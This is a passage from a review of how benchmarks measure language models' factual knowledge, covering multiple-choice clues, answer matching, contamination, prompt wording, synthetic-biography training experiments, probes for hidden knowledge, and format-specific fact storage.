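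PopQA's 16 question templates vary in how easy their answers are to guess. Seven ask for a person's name (father, mother, director, producer, screenwriter, composer and author), which is hard to guess. Six have a fairly short list of likely answers (occupation, genre, country, color, religion and sport). The other three, about capitals and birthplaces, fall somewhere in between.

The results in *When Not to Trust Language Models* only partly fit this sorting. Accuracy was often high for sport and country but fairly low for occupation, even though occupation also has a short list of common answers. This may be because the answer key can be quite specific. For the musician Michael Shelley, the required answer is "singer-songwriter", so a model that guesses "actor" or "politician" will be marked wrong.

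PopQA avoids the problem that Zhong and colleagues found. Its creators didn't tune the models or the prompts on facts of the same kind. Any solved examples in the prompt came one from each of the 15 other relations, so they could not show that "red" is a common answer to questions about color. The models could still have learned which answers are common from ordinary text. Accuracy on the director questions is therefore better evidence of stored facts than the average over all 16 relations.

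### Choosing an answer without the question

The options in a multiple-choice test can contain clues to the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured this by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question. They then tested it on items it had not seen. Where a benchmark had no training set, they trained on half of the test set and tested on the other half.

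| Benchmark | Chance | Choices-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA, a large set of graduate-level questions | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2, a test of common misconceptions | 50% | 83% |

The 39% on MMLU is not far below the 43.9% that the largest GPT-3 model scored in 2020 when it was shown the questions. The MMLU-Pro result is more surprising, because the fine-tuned model scored 31 points above chance on that benchmark and only 14 above chance on MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro has more options per question. The likely reason is that GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options for MMLU-Pro, and options written by a language model seem to differ from human-written ones in ways that another model can learn. If so, the extra options made random guessing less successful but made it easier to pick the correct answer from the options alone.

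The clues may be ones that a person would not notice. In an earlier version of TruthfulQA, the right answer was often the odd one out among four options. A later version has only two options per question, which removes that pattern, but Qwen3-4B still reached 83% accuracy without seeing the questions.

These figures show that the options contain clues, but they don't establish that models use them in an ordinary test. Qwen3-4B had to be trained to find them. Without that training, it scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when prompted with only the options, which is still more than twice the chance rate. Chandak and colleagues accept that a model may ignore the clues when it also sees the question. But a different model might find clues that theirs missed, so 39% and 41% are not upper limits on what the options give away.

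### Clues and reconstructed questions

A model that isn't shown the question can also do well by inferring it from the options. Suppose the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, which is a shallow trick. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling, because most of the items are hard to recycle, and choose the can. The second route requires knowledge of which items are recyclable, which is what the question was meant to test.

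In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish using a shortcut from inferring the missing question. They gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet only the answer options and had each model reason step by step, choose an answer and guess the question. Another language model compared the guessed question with the real one. An item counted as having a shortcut only if the models chose correctly and the guessed question did not match. The judging model agreed with human annotators on 82% of a sample of these decisions.

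This made a particular difference for TruthfulQA, where the models chose the right answer without the question on 83% of items, but only 6% of items counted as having a shortcut. The share was 12% for both MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Ten models that took the full MMLU test, with the questions included, averaged 76% on the items with shortcuts and 80% on the rest. If they had relied heavily on shortcuts, they should have scored higher on the items that had them.

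The 12% figure is a reasonable estimate of the share of MMLU items with shortcuts, but the true share could be higher. If a test item was in a model's training data, the model might recover the question from the options alone. *BenchMarker* would count this as reconstructing the question, even though the model relied on memory of the test rather than knowledge of the subject. This is a real possibility for TruthfulQA, since the same study found 47% of its items online. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to how it chose its answer.

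### Taking the options away

The simplest way to prevent clues in the options is not to show them. Chandak and colleagues call their version of this answer matching. The model being tested sees only the question and writes an answer in its own words. A second model then receives the question, the written answer and a reference answer, and judges whether the two answers mean the same thing. The second model doesn't need knowledge of the subject because it has the reference answer. The more common practice is to have a language model judge answers without a reference.

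To check the grading, the researchers used Scott's π, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. They began with hard mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers reliably, and compared several ways of grading Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | Agreement with the program (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
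| Answer matching by a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 judging without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Standard multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Likelihood scoring of each option, with the options hidden | 0.07 |

Multiple choice did badly mainly because it overstated what the model could solve. In 85% of the cases where its result differed from the program's, the model got credit for a problem it could not solve without the options.

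Subjects with answers in ordinary language need human graders. Two people, using web searches and calculators, graded four leading models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. On the 493 MMLU-Pro and 126 GPQA Diamond questions that both people considered suitable, grades from recent models matched the human grades about as well as the two people's grades matched each other, and even Qwen3-4B came close. Multiple-choice results matched the human grades much less well.

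Removing the options also changed how models ranked on these items. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma-3 27B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs both fell considerably. On GPQA Diamond, WizardLM 2 and Llama-4 Scout fell. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to rise. Chandak and colleagues suggest that their developers had optimized these three models for chat, where users rarely supply a list of options. Scores on GPQA Diamond, which had looked nearly solved, dropped by more than 20% across the models, and the best reached 60%.

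Answer matching doesn't work for many multiple-choice questions, because without their options they make no sense or have several good answers. Removing these questions cut the datasets by more than half and left a larger share of science and mathematics. The researchers also didn't test whether a model could get credit for a vague answer or a list of several answers. Answer matching often cost less than multiple-choice testing, even though it needs a second model to grade the answers, because models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider.

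A model may recognize a stored fact in a list of options and still fail to recall it unaided, so the drop in accuracy does not directly measure guessing either.

### Taking the right option away

In another test, *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) replaced the correct option in each question with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct answer. MMLU's question about the origin of the hyoid bone, for example, would offer three wrong sets of arches and this new option. A model that can recall the right arches should be able to reject all three, but one that has only learned to associate the phrase "second and third arches" with the question will not find that phrase among the options.

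They did this with 13,346 MMLU questions and with 950 questions from a private set of Spanish university-entrance material. On average, models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU in English and 50% on the private set in Spanish. Results for individual models on MMLU varied a great deal:

| Model | Original accuracy | With the right option replaced | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
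| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 17% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 53% |
| Llama-3-70B | 78% | 30% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 86% |

Sánchez Salido and colleagues took the losses as evidence that models rely on memorised associations. But GPT-3.5 also actively avoided the new option, since its 9% is well below the chance rate. The researchers plausibly suggest that this is because "none of the others" is common in real exams but seldom correct. Writers of exam guidelines advise against the option, and *BenchMarker* counts it as a writing error. The test therefore combines at least two effects, missing knowledge and a learned tendency to avoid one phrase, and the scores don't show how much each contributes.

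Format also matters. The two models with the smallest losses, DeepSeek-R1-70B and o3-mini, both reason before answering, which lets them reject the options one at a time. The other models were not told to reason or given solved examples, and the researchers note that either might have changed the results. The test gives good reason to doubt that a model scoring 86% on MMLU recalls 86% of the answers, but it doesn't provide a better estimate.

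### MMLU questions in the training data

The comparison between languages doesn't support the idea that models lost more on MMLU than on the private set because they had seen MMLU's questions in training. The English questions are the originals and have been public for longer, so models should have lost more on them than on the Spanish translation, but they lost 57% in English and 58% in Spanish. In a later, more cautious summary, *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, the same researchers (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026) report that models did slightly better on the private set to begin with, and conclude that difficulty matters more than exposure. They still see signs of partial contamination in the larger losses on MMLU.

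Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners*, tested three 7-billion-parameter models directly for memorised MMLU questions. They showed each model five examples and then the text of a question, and counted the question as memorised if the model reproduced all its options word for word. By this measure, each model had memorised between 6.5% and 7% of the questions. Accuracy on the memorised questions was on average 47% lower than on the rest, whereas contamination should raise it.

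Xu and colleagues concluded that rote learning and real learning are separate processes, but there may be a simpler explanation. One MMLU subject, moral scenarios, has 895 test questions, all with the same four options, such as "Wrong, Not wrong". A model could copy these options from the examples without memorising anything, and small models tend to score near chance on that subject. The memorised sets contained between 909 and 982 questions, so moral scenarios could account for most of them.

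*BenchMarker* more directly compares accuracy on questions that do and don't appear online. Balepur and colleagues searched the web for a sample of MMLU questions and found 45% of them, often on flashcard and tutoring sites. Ten models averaged 85% accuracy on the questions found online and 75% on the others. The 45% is probably an undercount, because the search system missed many questions that human annotators could find, though they agreed with 86% of its reports that a question was online.

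If exposure caused that whole difference, it would add about 4.5 points to an MMLU score. The real effect is probably smaller, because the material people copy onto flashcards is likely to be standard material that training text also covers in other forms. Across all 12 benchmarks in the study, leaving out the questions found online lowered each model's average by at most 1.4 points and did not change the ranking of the ten models.

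## The view that accuracy understates stored knowledge

A model can also answer wrongly about a fact it has stored. This happens whenever r, the share of stored facts that the model recalls, is below 1. Those who think accuracy understates knowledge argue that r is often well below 1 and depends on things a benchmark doesn't record, such as how a fact was worded in the training text.

### One prompt gives a lower bound

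The argument was initially about the wording of prompts. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) gave BERT the sentence "DirectX is developed by ___", and its top prediction for the blank was Intel. With "DirectX is created by ___", its top prediction was Microsoft, which is correct. The parameters were the same both times, so they probably stored a link between DirectX and Microsoft that the first prompt did not elicit. A fact may appear in a model's training data only in sentences worded differently from the prompt. Jiang and colleagues therefore treated the score from any one prompt as a lower bound on the model's knowledge, as Petroni and colleagues had done.

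They tried to raise that bound on LAMA, the fill-in-the-blank test. They collected new wordings from Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, and made others by translating existing prompts into German and back. These are the results for BERT-base, the smaller BERT model:

| Prompts | Accuracy on LAMA |
|---|---|
| One handwritten template per relation | 31.1% |
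| The best single prompt per relation, chosen on other facts | 34.1% |
| A weighted combination of prompts | 39.6% |
| Credit if any of about 40 prompts succeeds | 52.6% |

Some small changes in wording had large effects. For example, replacing "plays in" with "plays at" in the template for an athlete's position raised accuracy on that relation by 23 points.

A score is a true lower bound on stored knowledge only if the correct answers come from stored facts, and some of these don't. Always naming the most common answer scores 22.0%, and forty prompts give a model many chances to guess right, so the 52.6% does not measure knowledge. A wording can also do well because it favours common answers, as "was born in" did in Cao and colleagues' test of workplaces. Jiang and colleagues' second way of averaging gives every distinct answer equal weight, so always naming the most common one scores only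 2.2%. On that measure the weighted combination raised accuracy from 22.8% to 26.6%, a gain of 3.8 points instead of 8.5. Part of the original gain probably came from better guessing, but LAMA's templates seem to have missed some stored facts.

### A hundred thousand invented people

When a model trained on internet text answers a question correctly, it may have learned the fact from an article or seen the same question before. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, removed this uncertainty by writing all the training text themselves. (This is Yuanzhi Li, not the Bojie Li who devised the test of obscure facts.) They invented 100,000 people with unique names and drew a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer for each at random. The employer determined a sixth attribute, the city where the person worked.

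A program then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person. The attributes always came in the same order, and the wording of each sentence was drawn from about 50 templates. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." According to the other five sentences, she spent her early years in Princeton, had mentors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied communications, worked at Meta Platforms and was employed in Menlo Park.

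Allen-Zhu and Li trained a 124-million-parameter model, built like GPT-2, on these biographies alone for 540 passes. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, with questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" This taught the model the form of the questions and answers. Finally, they asked the same six questions about the other half. The model had trained on these people's biographies but not on any questions about them.

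By the end of the first stage, the model predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies with more than 99% accuracy. On the questions about the test half, it scored 9.7%. Much of that score came from birth dates, which it got right 33% of the time, and it did poorly on the other attributes. A model with 682 million parameters, trained on the biographies 1,350 times, still could not answer the questions reliably.

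The model can learn to recite a biography without linking every fact to the person's name. The birth date and birth city appear before the employer, so the model can use them to predict it. The program could choose from 67,200 dates and 200 cities, which makes about 13.4 million combinations for only 100,000 people, so these two details together identify almost everyone. The model can learn that whoever was born in Princeton on October 2, 1996 works at Meta without linking Meta to the name Anya Briar Forger. A question supplies the name but not the birth date or city. The model sometimes recalled the birth date because it was the only detail that came directly after the name in every biography.

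### Rewriting and shuffling the biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li then changed the training text while keeping the facts the same:

| Training text about each person | Accuracy on the test half |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| One biography with its sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five biographies in different words, same order | 41% |
| Five biographies in the same words, different orders | 70% |
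| Five biographies in different words and different orders | 96.6% |
| One biography, with the questions about the other half mixed in from the start | 86.6% |

Shuffling helps because it stops the model from relying on a fixed sequence of attributes. If the employer comes after the birth city in one version and before it in another, the name is the only detail that always comes before the employer. Shuffling each biography only once doesn't achieve this, since each person still has one fixed biography to memorise. It even lowers the score, probably because the birth date no longer follows the name in most biographies.

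The last row shows that the timing of the questions also matters. When the model saw questions about half of the people throughout training, it first learned those people's facts from the questions. It then gradually learned to connect facts in question form with the biographies, and this carried over to the people it had seen no questions about.

These results show how popularity could raise accuracy on PopQA through better recall alone. The models in the first and fifth rows could both predict an attribute almost perfectly where it appeared in a biography, so by that test they had stored the same facts, but their accuracy on questions differed by 87 points. People write about famous subjects in many different ways, so popularity could raise r even if it left s, the share of facts stored, unchanged.

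However, a fact may not need to appear in varied wording itself. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five reworded and shuffled biographies, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect, so the model seems to have learned from the celebrity data how to store facts of this kind under a person's name.

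### Where the model holds a fact

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to see what had changed inside the model. A probe is a small model trained to read information from a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Their probes were almost linear, so they could do little more than take weighted sums of the activations. This makes a probe less likely to work out the answer on its own.

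The first kind of probe used the activations just before each of the six attributes in a biography to predict all the attributes still to come. For the model trained on one biography per person, a probe identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the point where the employer's name was due, when its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. For the model trained on five reworded and shuffled versions of each biography, the probes predicted all six attributes almost perfectly right after the person's name.

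The second kind of probe used only the activations for a person's name, with no biography. Across the training texts, its accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on questions. Fine-tuning on questions therefore worked only when training had already linked the facts to the name.

Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a fill-in-the-blank model similar to BERT. It had trouble with answers such as "Bellevue, WA", even after rewriting and shuffling, probably because it could fill in the city from the state beside it, so training did less to link the city to the person.

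Whether the 9.7% understates what the first model had stored depends on what counts as storing a fact. The model could recite Anya Briar Forger's employer at the right point in her biography, so its parameters held that information in some form. But the employer could not be recovered with the name-only probe, and one could reasonably say that the model had stored a text about her without storing the fact that she worked at Meta. The experiment shows that a model can recite texts yet answer very few questions about them. A gap this wide is probably unusual in models trained on the internet, where many subjects resemble the celebrities in this experiment.

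### A measure based on ranking

*LUMOS* (2026) criticizes studies of models' outputs and internal states for rarely checking what was in the models' training data. Allen-Zhu and Li knew exactly what their model was trained on, but researchers studying released models usually don't, so they need another way to test whether a fact is stored. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) proposed a test under which a model knows a fact to the extent that it scores correct answers above plausible wrong ones.

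For one question, they pair every correct answer with every wrong answer and calculate

K = (pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score) / (all pairs).

Different wordings of the right answer count as separate correct answers. K depends on the scoring method, which can be any way of using the model to give each answer a number. An external method uses only the model's token probabilities, while an internal method can also use the model's activations. If an internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, Gekhman and colleagues call the difference "hidden knowledge".

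Take an invented question about whom someone married, with two correct answers, "Tom Hale" and "Thomas Hale", and three wrong ones:

| Answer | Correct? | External score | Internal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Voss | No | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Tom Hale | Yes | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Mark Lind | No | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Thomas Hale | Yes | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| John Hale | No | 0.02 | 0.30 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the three wrong ones gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. By the external scores, "Tom Hale" ranks above "Mark Lind" and "John Hale", and "Thomas Hale" ranks above only "John Hale", so K = 3/6 = 0.5. By the internal scores, both correct answers rank above all three wrong ones, so K = 1. If the external scores are the model's probabilities, its most likely answer is "Peter Voss", and the model would get no credit on a benchmark.

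The relative gap is the difference between the two values of K, divided by the external value. Here it is (1 − 0.5)/0.5, or 100%. A relative gap of 40% could mean that average K rises from 0.5 to 0.7, but it does not mean that 40% of the facts are hidden.

One question from Gekhman and colleagues' study is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2, a Google model, gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. The two correct answers and four wrong ones formed eight correct-wrong pairs, and K was 3/8 when the answers were scored by probability and 8/8 when they were scored by the internal method.

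This example also shows a weakness of K, which counts only the order of the internal scores. Those scores were meant to be probabilities that an answer is correct, yet "Volvo Buses" got only 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080, barely more than the 0.065 for "BMW Group". K can therefore be perfect even when a very small margin separates answers that the internal method scores as unlikely.

### Hidden knowledge in three open models

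Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 in versions with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used about 1,700 questions from EntityQuestions on the four hard-to-guess relations: spouse, manufacturer, record label and author. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer and sampled another 1,000 answers. If the answer in the dataset's key was not among them, they added it by hand. A separate language model then marked every answer as correct or wrong.

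Of the three external methods, one scored an answer by the probability of generating it, and another adjusted that probability for length. The third had the model judge whether a proposed answer to the question was correct, and measured how strongly the model favoured "correct" over "incorrect". This last method, which tests recognition, did better than the other two for every model and relation.

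The internal method was a linear probe that took as input the model's activations for a question and a proposed answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 other questions about the same four relations, each with one correct and one wrong answer. They used only questions the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding, so that the probe would learn to tell a right answer from a wrong one when the model knows the fact. A probe trained on a mix of known and unknown facts might learn only to detect whether the model knows the subject.

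The probe gave a higher average K than the best external method in all 12 combinations of model and relation. The average relative gap was 40%, but it ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. If such gaps also affect benchmark scores, a comparison between two such models would partly reflect how well each one expresses its stored knowledge.

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. For 9% of all questions, the model never generated the right answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one. Under a stricter rule, which also required the right answer to have a probability below 1%, the figure was 7.2%. In those cases, even many more attempts would rarely have produced the answer.

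Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, which makes the results easier to compare with ordinary accuracy:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Probe chooses from the sampled answers | 23.7% |
| Probe chooses after the right answer is added | 32.0% |
| Credit if any sampled answer is correct | 44.3% |

If a fact counts as stored when the probe ranks a right answer first, the models had stored about 50% more facts than they stated under greedy decoding. Using the probe to choose among sampled answers recovered only a small part of this difference, because many of the right answers were not in the samples. The 44.3% is a less useful estimate of knowledge, since some correct answers among 1,000 attempts will be lucky guesses.

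### What the probe may have learned

A high K is evidence of stored facts only if the probe reads those facts from the model rather than learning to answer the questions itself. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) summarise two older warnings about probes in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* A probe can find information that the model never uses, and its success may reflect what it learned from its training labels.

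Several features of Gekhman and colleagues' design guard against this. K compares answers to the same question, so a probe can't do well just by recognizing easy questions. The researchers removed test questions from the training set and, for questions about spouses, also ensured that the subject of a training question was never the answer to a test question, or the reverse. Training on 1,000 questions worked almost as well as training on 2,000, which would be surprising if the probe were memorizing separate facts. The right answers that the model never generated had very low probabilities, so the probe was not just ranking answers by how likely the model was to generate them.

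Other explanations are possible. The filters did not generally remove answers shared between the training and test sets, and a record label can be the right answer for many musicians. As Zhong and colleagues found with LAMA, a simple program can learn from training facts which answers are common. The correct and wrong answers used for training may also have differed in form, since every correct answer was a greedy answer that matched the dataset's key exactly, while the wrong answers were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. The probe could have learned to prefer answers written as they are in the key, which would particularly help the right answers that the researchers added by hand.

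Luck could also explain some of the 9%. With only four wrong answers, as in the Volvo example, random scoring would rank a single right answer first a fifth of the time. This is unlikely to matter much for spouses, because the grading counts imply an average of about 220 wrong answers per question. It could matter more for relations with fewer plausible answers.

Gekhman and colleagues do not report training the same probe on random labels, on the text of the answers alone, or on another model's activations. Any of these controls would help show how much of the probe's accuracy came from the model being tested. Their result is good evidence that the three models store more knowledge than their answers show, but the size of the gap is less certain.

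Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions to logical arguments and found that ten simple features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. For a 4-billion-parameter model, these features reached an AUC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. AUC is the chance that a random correct item scores above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot, but answers that are short names can contain far fewer such clues.

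Their main experiment points to a simpler kind of hidden knowledge. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model answered yes every time and scored 50%, because half of the conclusions did follow. A probe on its activations reached an AUC of 0.964. But the difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" reached an AUC of 0.887 without a probe, and moving the cutoff between the two answers raised accuracy to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUC advantage over the output scores shrank to 0.008.

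A badly placed cutoff can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues reported, because adding the same amount to every score leaves K unchanged. They also compared the probe with the model's own judgement of each answer. But the logic experiment shows that a model can have low accuracy even when its output probabilities contain good information, which a tester can read without a probe.

### Probes on more realistic data

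Earlier work on probes often used true and false statements that were easy to tell apart. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis et al., 2025) repeated a well-known study in which the false statements came from random substitutions, such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". A probe on the middle layer of Llama 2 classified the statements with 83% accuracy on topics the probe had not been trained on.

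They then made the false statements harder by choosing ones to which the model assigned about the same probability as the true ones, and accuracy fell to 77%. In a third test, the statements were Llama 2's own answers to TriviaQA questions, and accuracy was only 59%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The last result doesn't directly contradict Gekhman and colleagues. Servedio and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly in about half of ten attempts, and these are likely to be the hardest to judge. Their probe also had to sort answers to different questions into true and false, while K compares answers to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues took the wrong answers from the models' own output, so their test was less artificial than the random substitutions. But they used the same four question templates for training and testing, and Servedio and colleagues'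 results give reason to doubt that a probe trained this way would work as well on the varied questions of a benchmark like Natural Questions.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that a model's internal signals mostly reflect whether it is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether its answer is true. Methods that read these signals were much worse at detecting wrong answers that drew on real knowledge of the subject. For Llama, their AUC on such answers was between about 0.48 and 0.69. A probe that favours answers connected with the subject would often rank the right one first, because right answers usually have that connection, but this would be weaker evidence that the model had stored the exact fact.

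Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran one of the missing controls on a related task. Their probes predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, using only the model's activations for the question. They compared these with probes that made the same prediction from another model's activations. Using the model's own activations gave no general advantage on the full test sets, largely because the models tended to get the same questions right and wrong.

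Ashuach and colleagues found that, on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations predicted its correctness better than the other model's activations did for factual questions, but not for mathematics. The advantage was small, closing about 5% of the gap between the best probe of another model's activations and perfect prediction. It still suggests that a model's activations contain some information about its own factual recall that another model's activations lack. Repeating the comparison with Gekhman and colleagues' answer-ranking probes, using only facts that one model states and another doesn't, would be a stronger test of hidden knowledge.

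## The view that there is no single store of facts to measure

The views described so far differ on how far accuracy departs from s, the share of the tested facts that a model has stored, but they all assume that s exists. On each view, a fact is either in the parameters or not, and every question about it draws on the same copy, whatever the format. A database works like this, returning the same record for every query about the capital of France. A language model might instead hold one trace of the fact that helps it complete a sentence and another that helps it choose among four options, in which case there would be no single s for a benchmark to overstate or understate.

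### Does the model know that platypuses are mammals?

The word "know" can refer to several properties. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions that a tester could check on a language model. Under a demanding definition taken from the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, a model knows a true statement only if it is confident of the statement and everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it. A more pragmatic definition, from J. L. Austin, requires only that the belief usually leads to correct predictions on relevant matters.

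They tried these definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so under the demanding definition the model doesn't know that they are. Under the pragmatic definition it does know this, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right for almost every mammal. A benchmark would probably ask only whether platypuses are mammals and mark the answer correct.

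Researchers disagree about how to define knowledge. In a survey by Fierro and colleagues, 52% of the computer scientists favored defining it as true belief, while 49% of the philosophers rejected this. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a model "encodes" a fact if it can reproduce it in a setting close to the training text, but "knows" it only if it answers correctly across a range of equivalent contexts. How the parameters hold a fact, however, is an empirical question that definitions can't settle.

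### A prediction about training

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) looked for separate copies of the same fact, first in how a model learns and then in its parameters. For the training study, they used OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public checkpoints from throughout training. They took 46 facts from each of five relations: a country's capital, a country's official language, a landmark's country, a company's headquarters city, and a musician's instrument. They asked for each of the 230 facts in six formats, with ten wordings per format.

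| Format | Example | Facts that appeared on time |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence completion | "The capital city of France is" | 31.9% |
| Fill in the blank | "The capital city of France is ___." | 47.4% |
| Open question | "What is the capital city of France?" | 49.7% |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four cities to choose from | 72.3% |
| Negative multiple choice | "What is NOT the capital city of France?", with two cities | 41.9% |
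| True or false | "The capital city of France is Paris." | 65.3% |

Elhelo and colleagues tested 105 checkpoints, 100 of them from pretraining, to find when each fact appeared in each format. At each checkpoint, they took the probability of the first token of the correct answer, rescaled it so that chance was 0 and certainty was 1, and averaged it over the wordings. They counted a fact as having appeared in a format once this average passed 0.6. With four options, that requires an average probability above 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.70. They counted the model as able to handle a format once at least a quarter of the facts had appeared in it.

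If every format draws on one store, a fact should appear in a format as soon as it has appeared in some other format and the model can handle this one. In symbols,

E(fact, format) ≤ max(E(fact, any other format), E(format)),

where E is the checkpoint at which each thing first happens. For example, the model could handle multiple choice from about 99,000 training steps. A capital that it first supplied in a blank at 85,000 steps should therefore appear in multiple choice by 99,000.

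This prediction failed in 47.9% of the 1,031 combinations of fact and format that could test it. For a larger model, OLMo-3.1-32B, it failed in 50.3%. These rates exclude failures in which the model had lost the fact elsewhere, or lost its competence at the format, by the expected checkpoint, and that exclusion favored the prediction. Changing the cutoff from 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.8 made little difference for the smaller model, but at 0.8 the larger model's failure rate fell to 33.5%.

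A single store could produce many of these failures. Under the test, a fact should appear in a format at the first checkpoint where the model can handle that format, but as few as a quarter of the facts may have appeared in it by then. If the model improves at a format gradually, many facts will appear late even if the model has only one copy of each. Sentence completion has a further problem, because "The capital city of France is" can reasonably continue with "a" or "one of", which lowers the probability of "Paris".

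Some of the failures may also occur because recall is harder than recognition. Facts that had appeared in either kind of multiple choice appeared on time in the other formats, excluding true or false, in only 3% to 42% of cases. For facts that had appeared in one of the three recall formats, the range was 40% to 90%. A single weak copy of a fact could be enough for the model to recognize "Paris" in a list but not to produce it. Facts that the model could supply in a blank reliably appeared in open questions, as one would expect if those two formats share a store.

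### Facts that are easier in some formats than others

Elhelo and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on a cutoff. If facts and formats affected the model separately, the log-probability of a correct answer would be a simple sum:

log p = overall average + fact effect + format effect + variation between wordings.

As an invented example, suppose the log-probability of the correct answer in open questions is −0.5 for France's capital and −1.5 for Bhutan's. If the value for France is −0.2 in multiple choice, the value for Bhutan should be −1.2, because the gap between the two countries should stay the same. A consistent departure from this pattern is an interaction between fact and format.

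The interaction was statistically significant at every checkpoint. It accounted for 4% of the variance early in pretraining and 23% in the final model, where the rest came from differences between facts (35%), formats (3%), and wordings (39%).

The interaction rules out a simple sum of fact and format effects, but not a single store of facts. A log-probability cannot rise above zero, so an easier format can raise it only slightly for a fact the model already states with near certainty, but can raise it much more for a less certain one. This limit alone would create an interaction. The fact effect was larger than the interaction, so a fact that was easy in one format also tended to be easy in the others.

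### Removing a fact from one format

Elhelo and colleagues tested the idea of separate copies more directly by searching four models for components that support one fact in one format. The components were neurons and attention heads; the heads carry information from one token to another. For each pair of fact and format, such as the capital of France asked as an open question, they trained a mask, a list of components to switch off.

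The training favored masks that met four conditions. Switching off the components had to push the probability of "Paris" down to chance. When the researchers replaced "France" with a string such as "xx", copying in the components' activations from the original question had to bring the answer back. Neither operation was supposed to affect answers about other countries' capitals in the same format, or about France's capital in other formats. Finally, the mask had to be small.

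The paper's main example is official languages in OLMo-2-7B. Switching off the components for a fact in one format cut accuracy on that fact in that format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. Copying in the components' activations restored 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost by hiding the country's name. The other relations and models showed a similar pattern. In Gemma-2-27B, which the researchers tested on two relations, the cuts in accuracy ranged from 10% to 93%.

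If the model kept one shared copy of each fact, removing that copy should damage the fact in every format, and removing the mechanism for reading facts in one format should damage every fact in that format. Neither happened, and Elhelo and colleagues conclude that the components they found are specific to both the fact and the format.

However, they trained the masks to be specific. Penalizing damage elsewhere favors components that do little elsewhere, so the 8% is partly a result of how they trained the masks. They tested the masks on new wordings, but only in the formats used in training. A fact could be stored in a large set of components shared across formats, plus a few extra ones for each format, and the search would select the extra ones.

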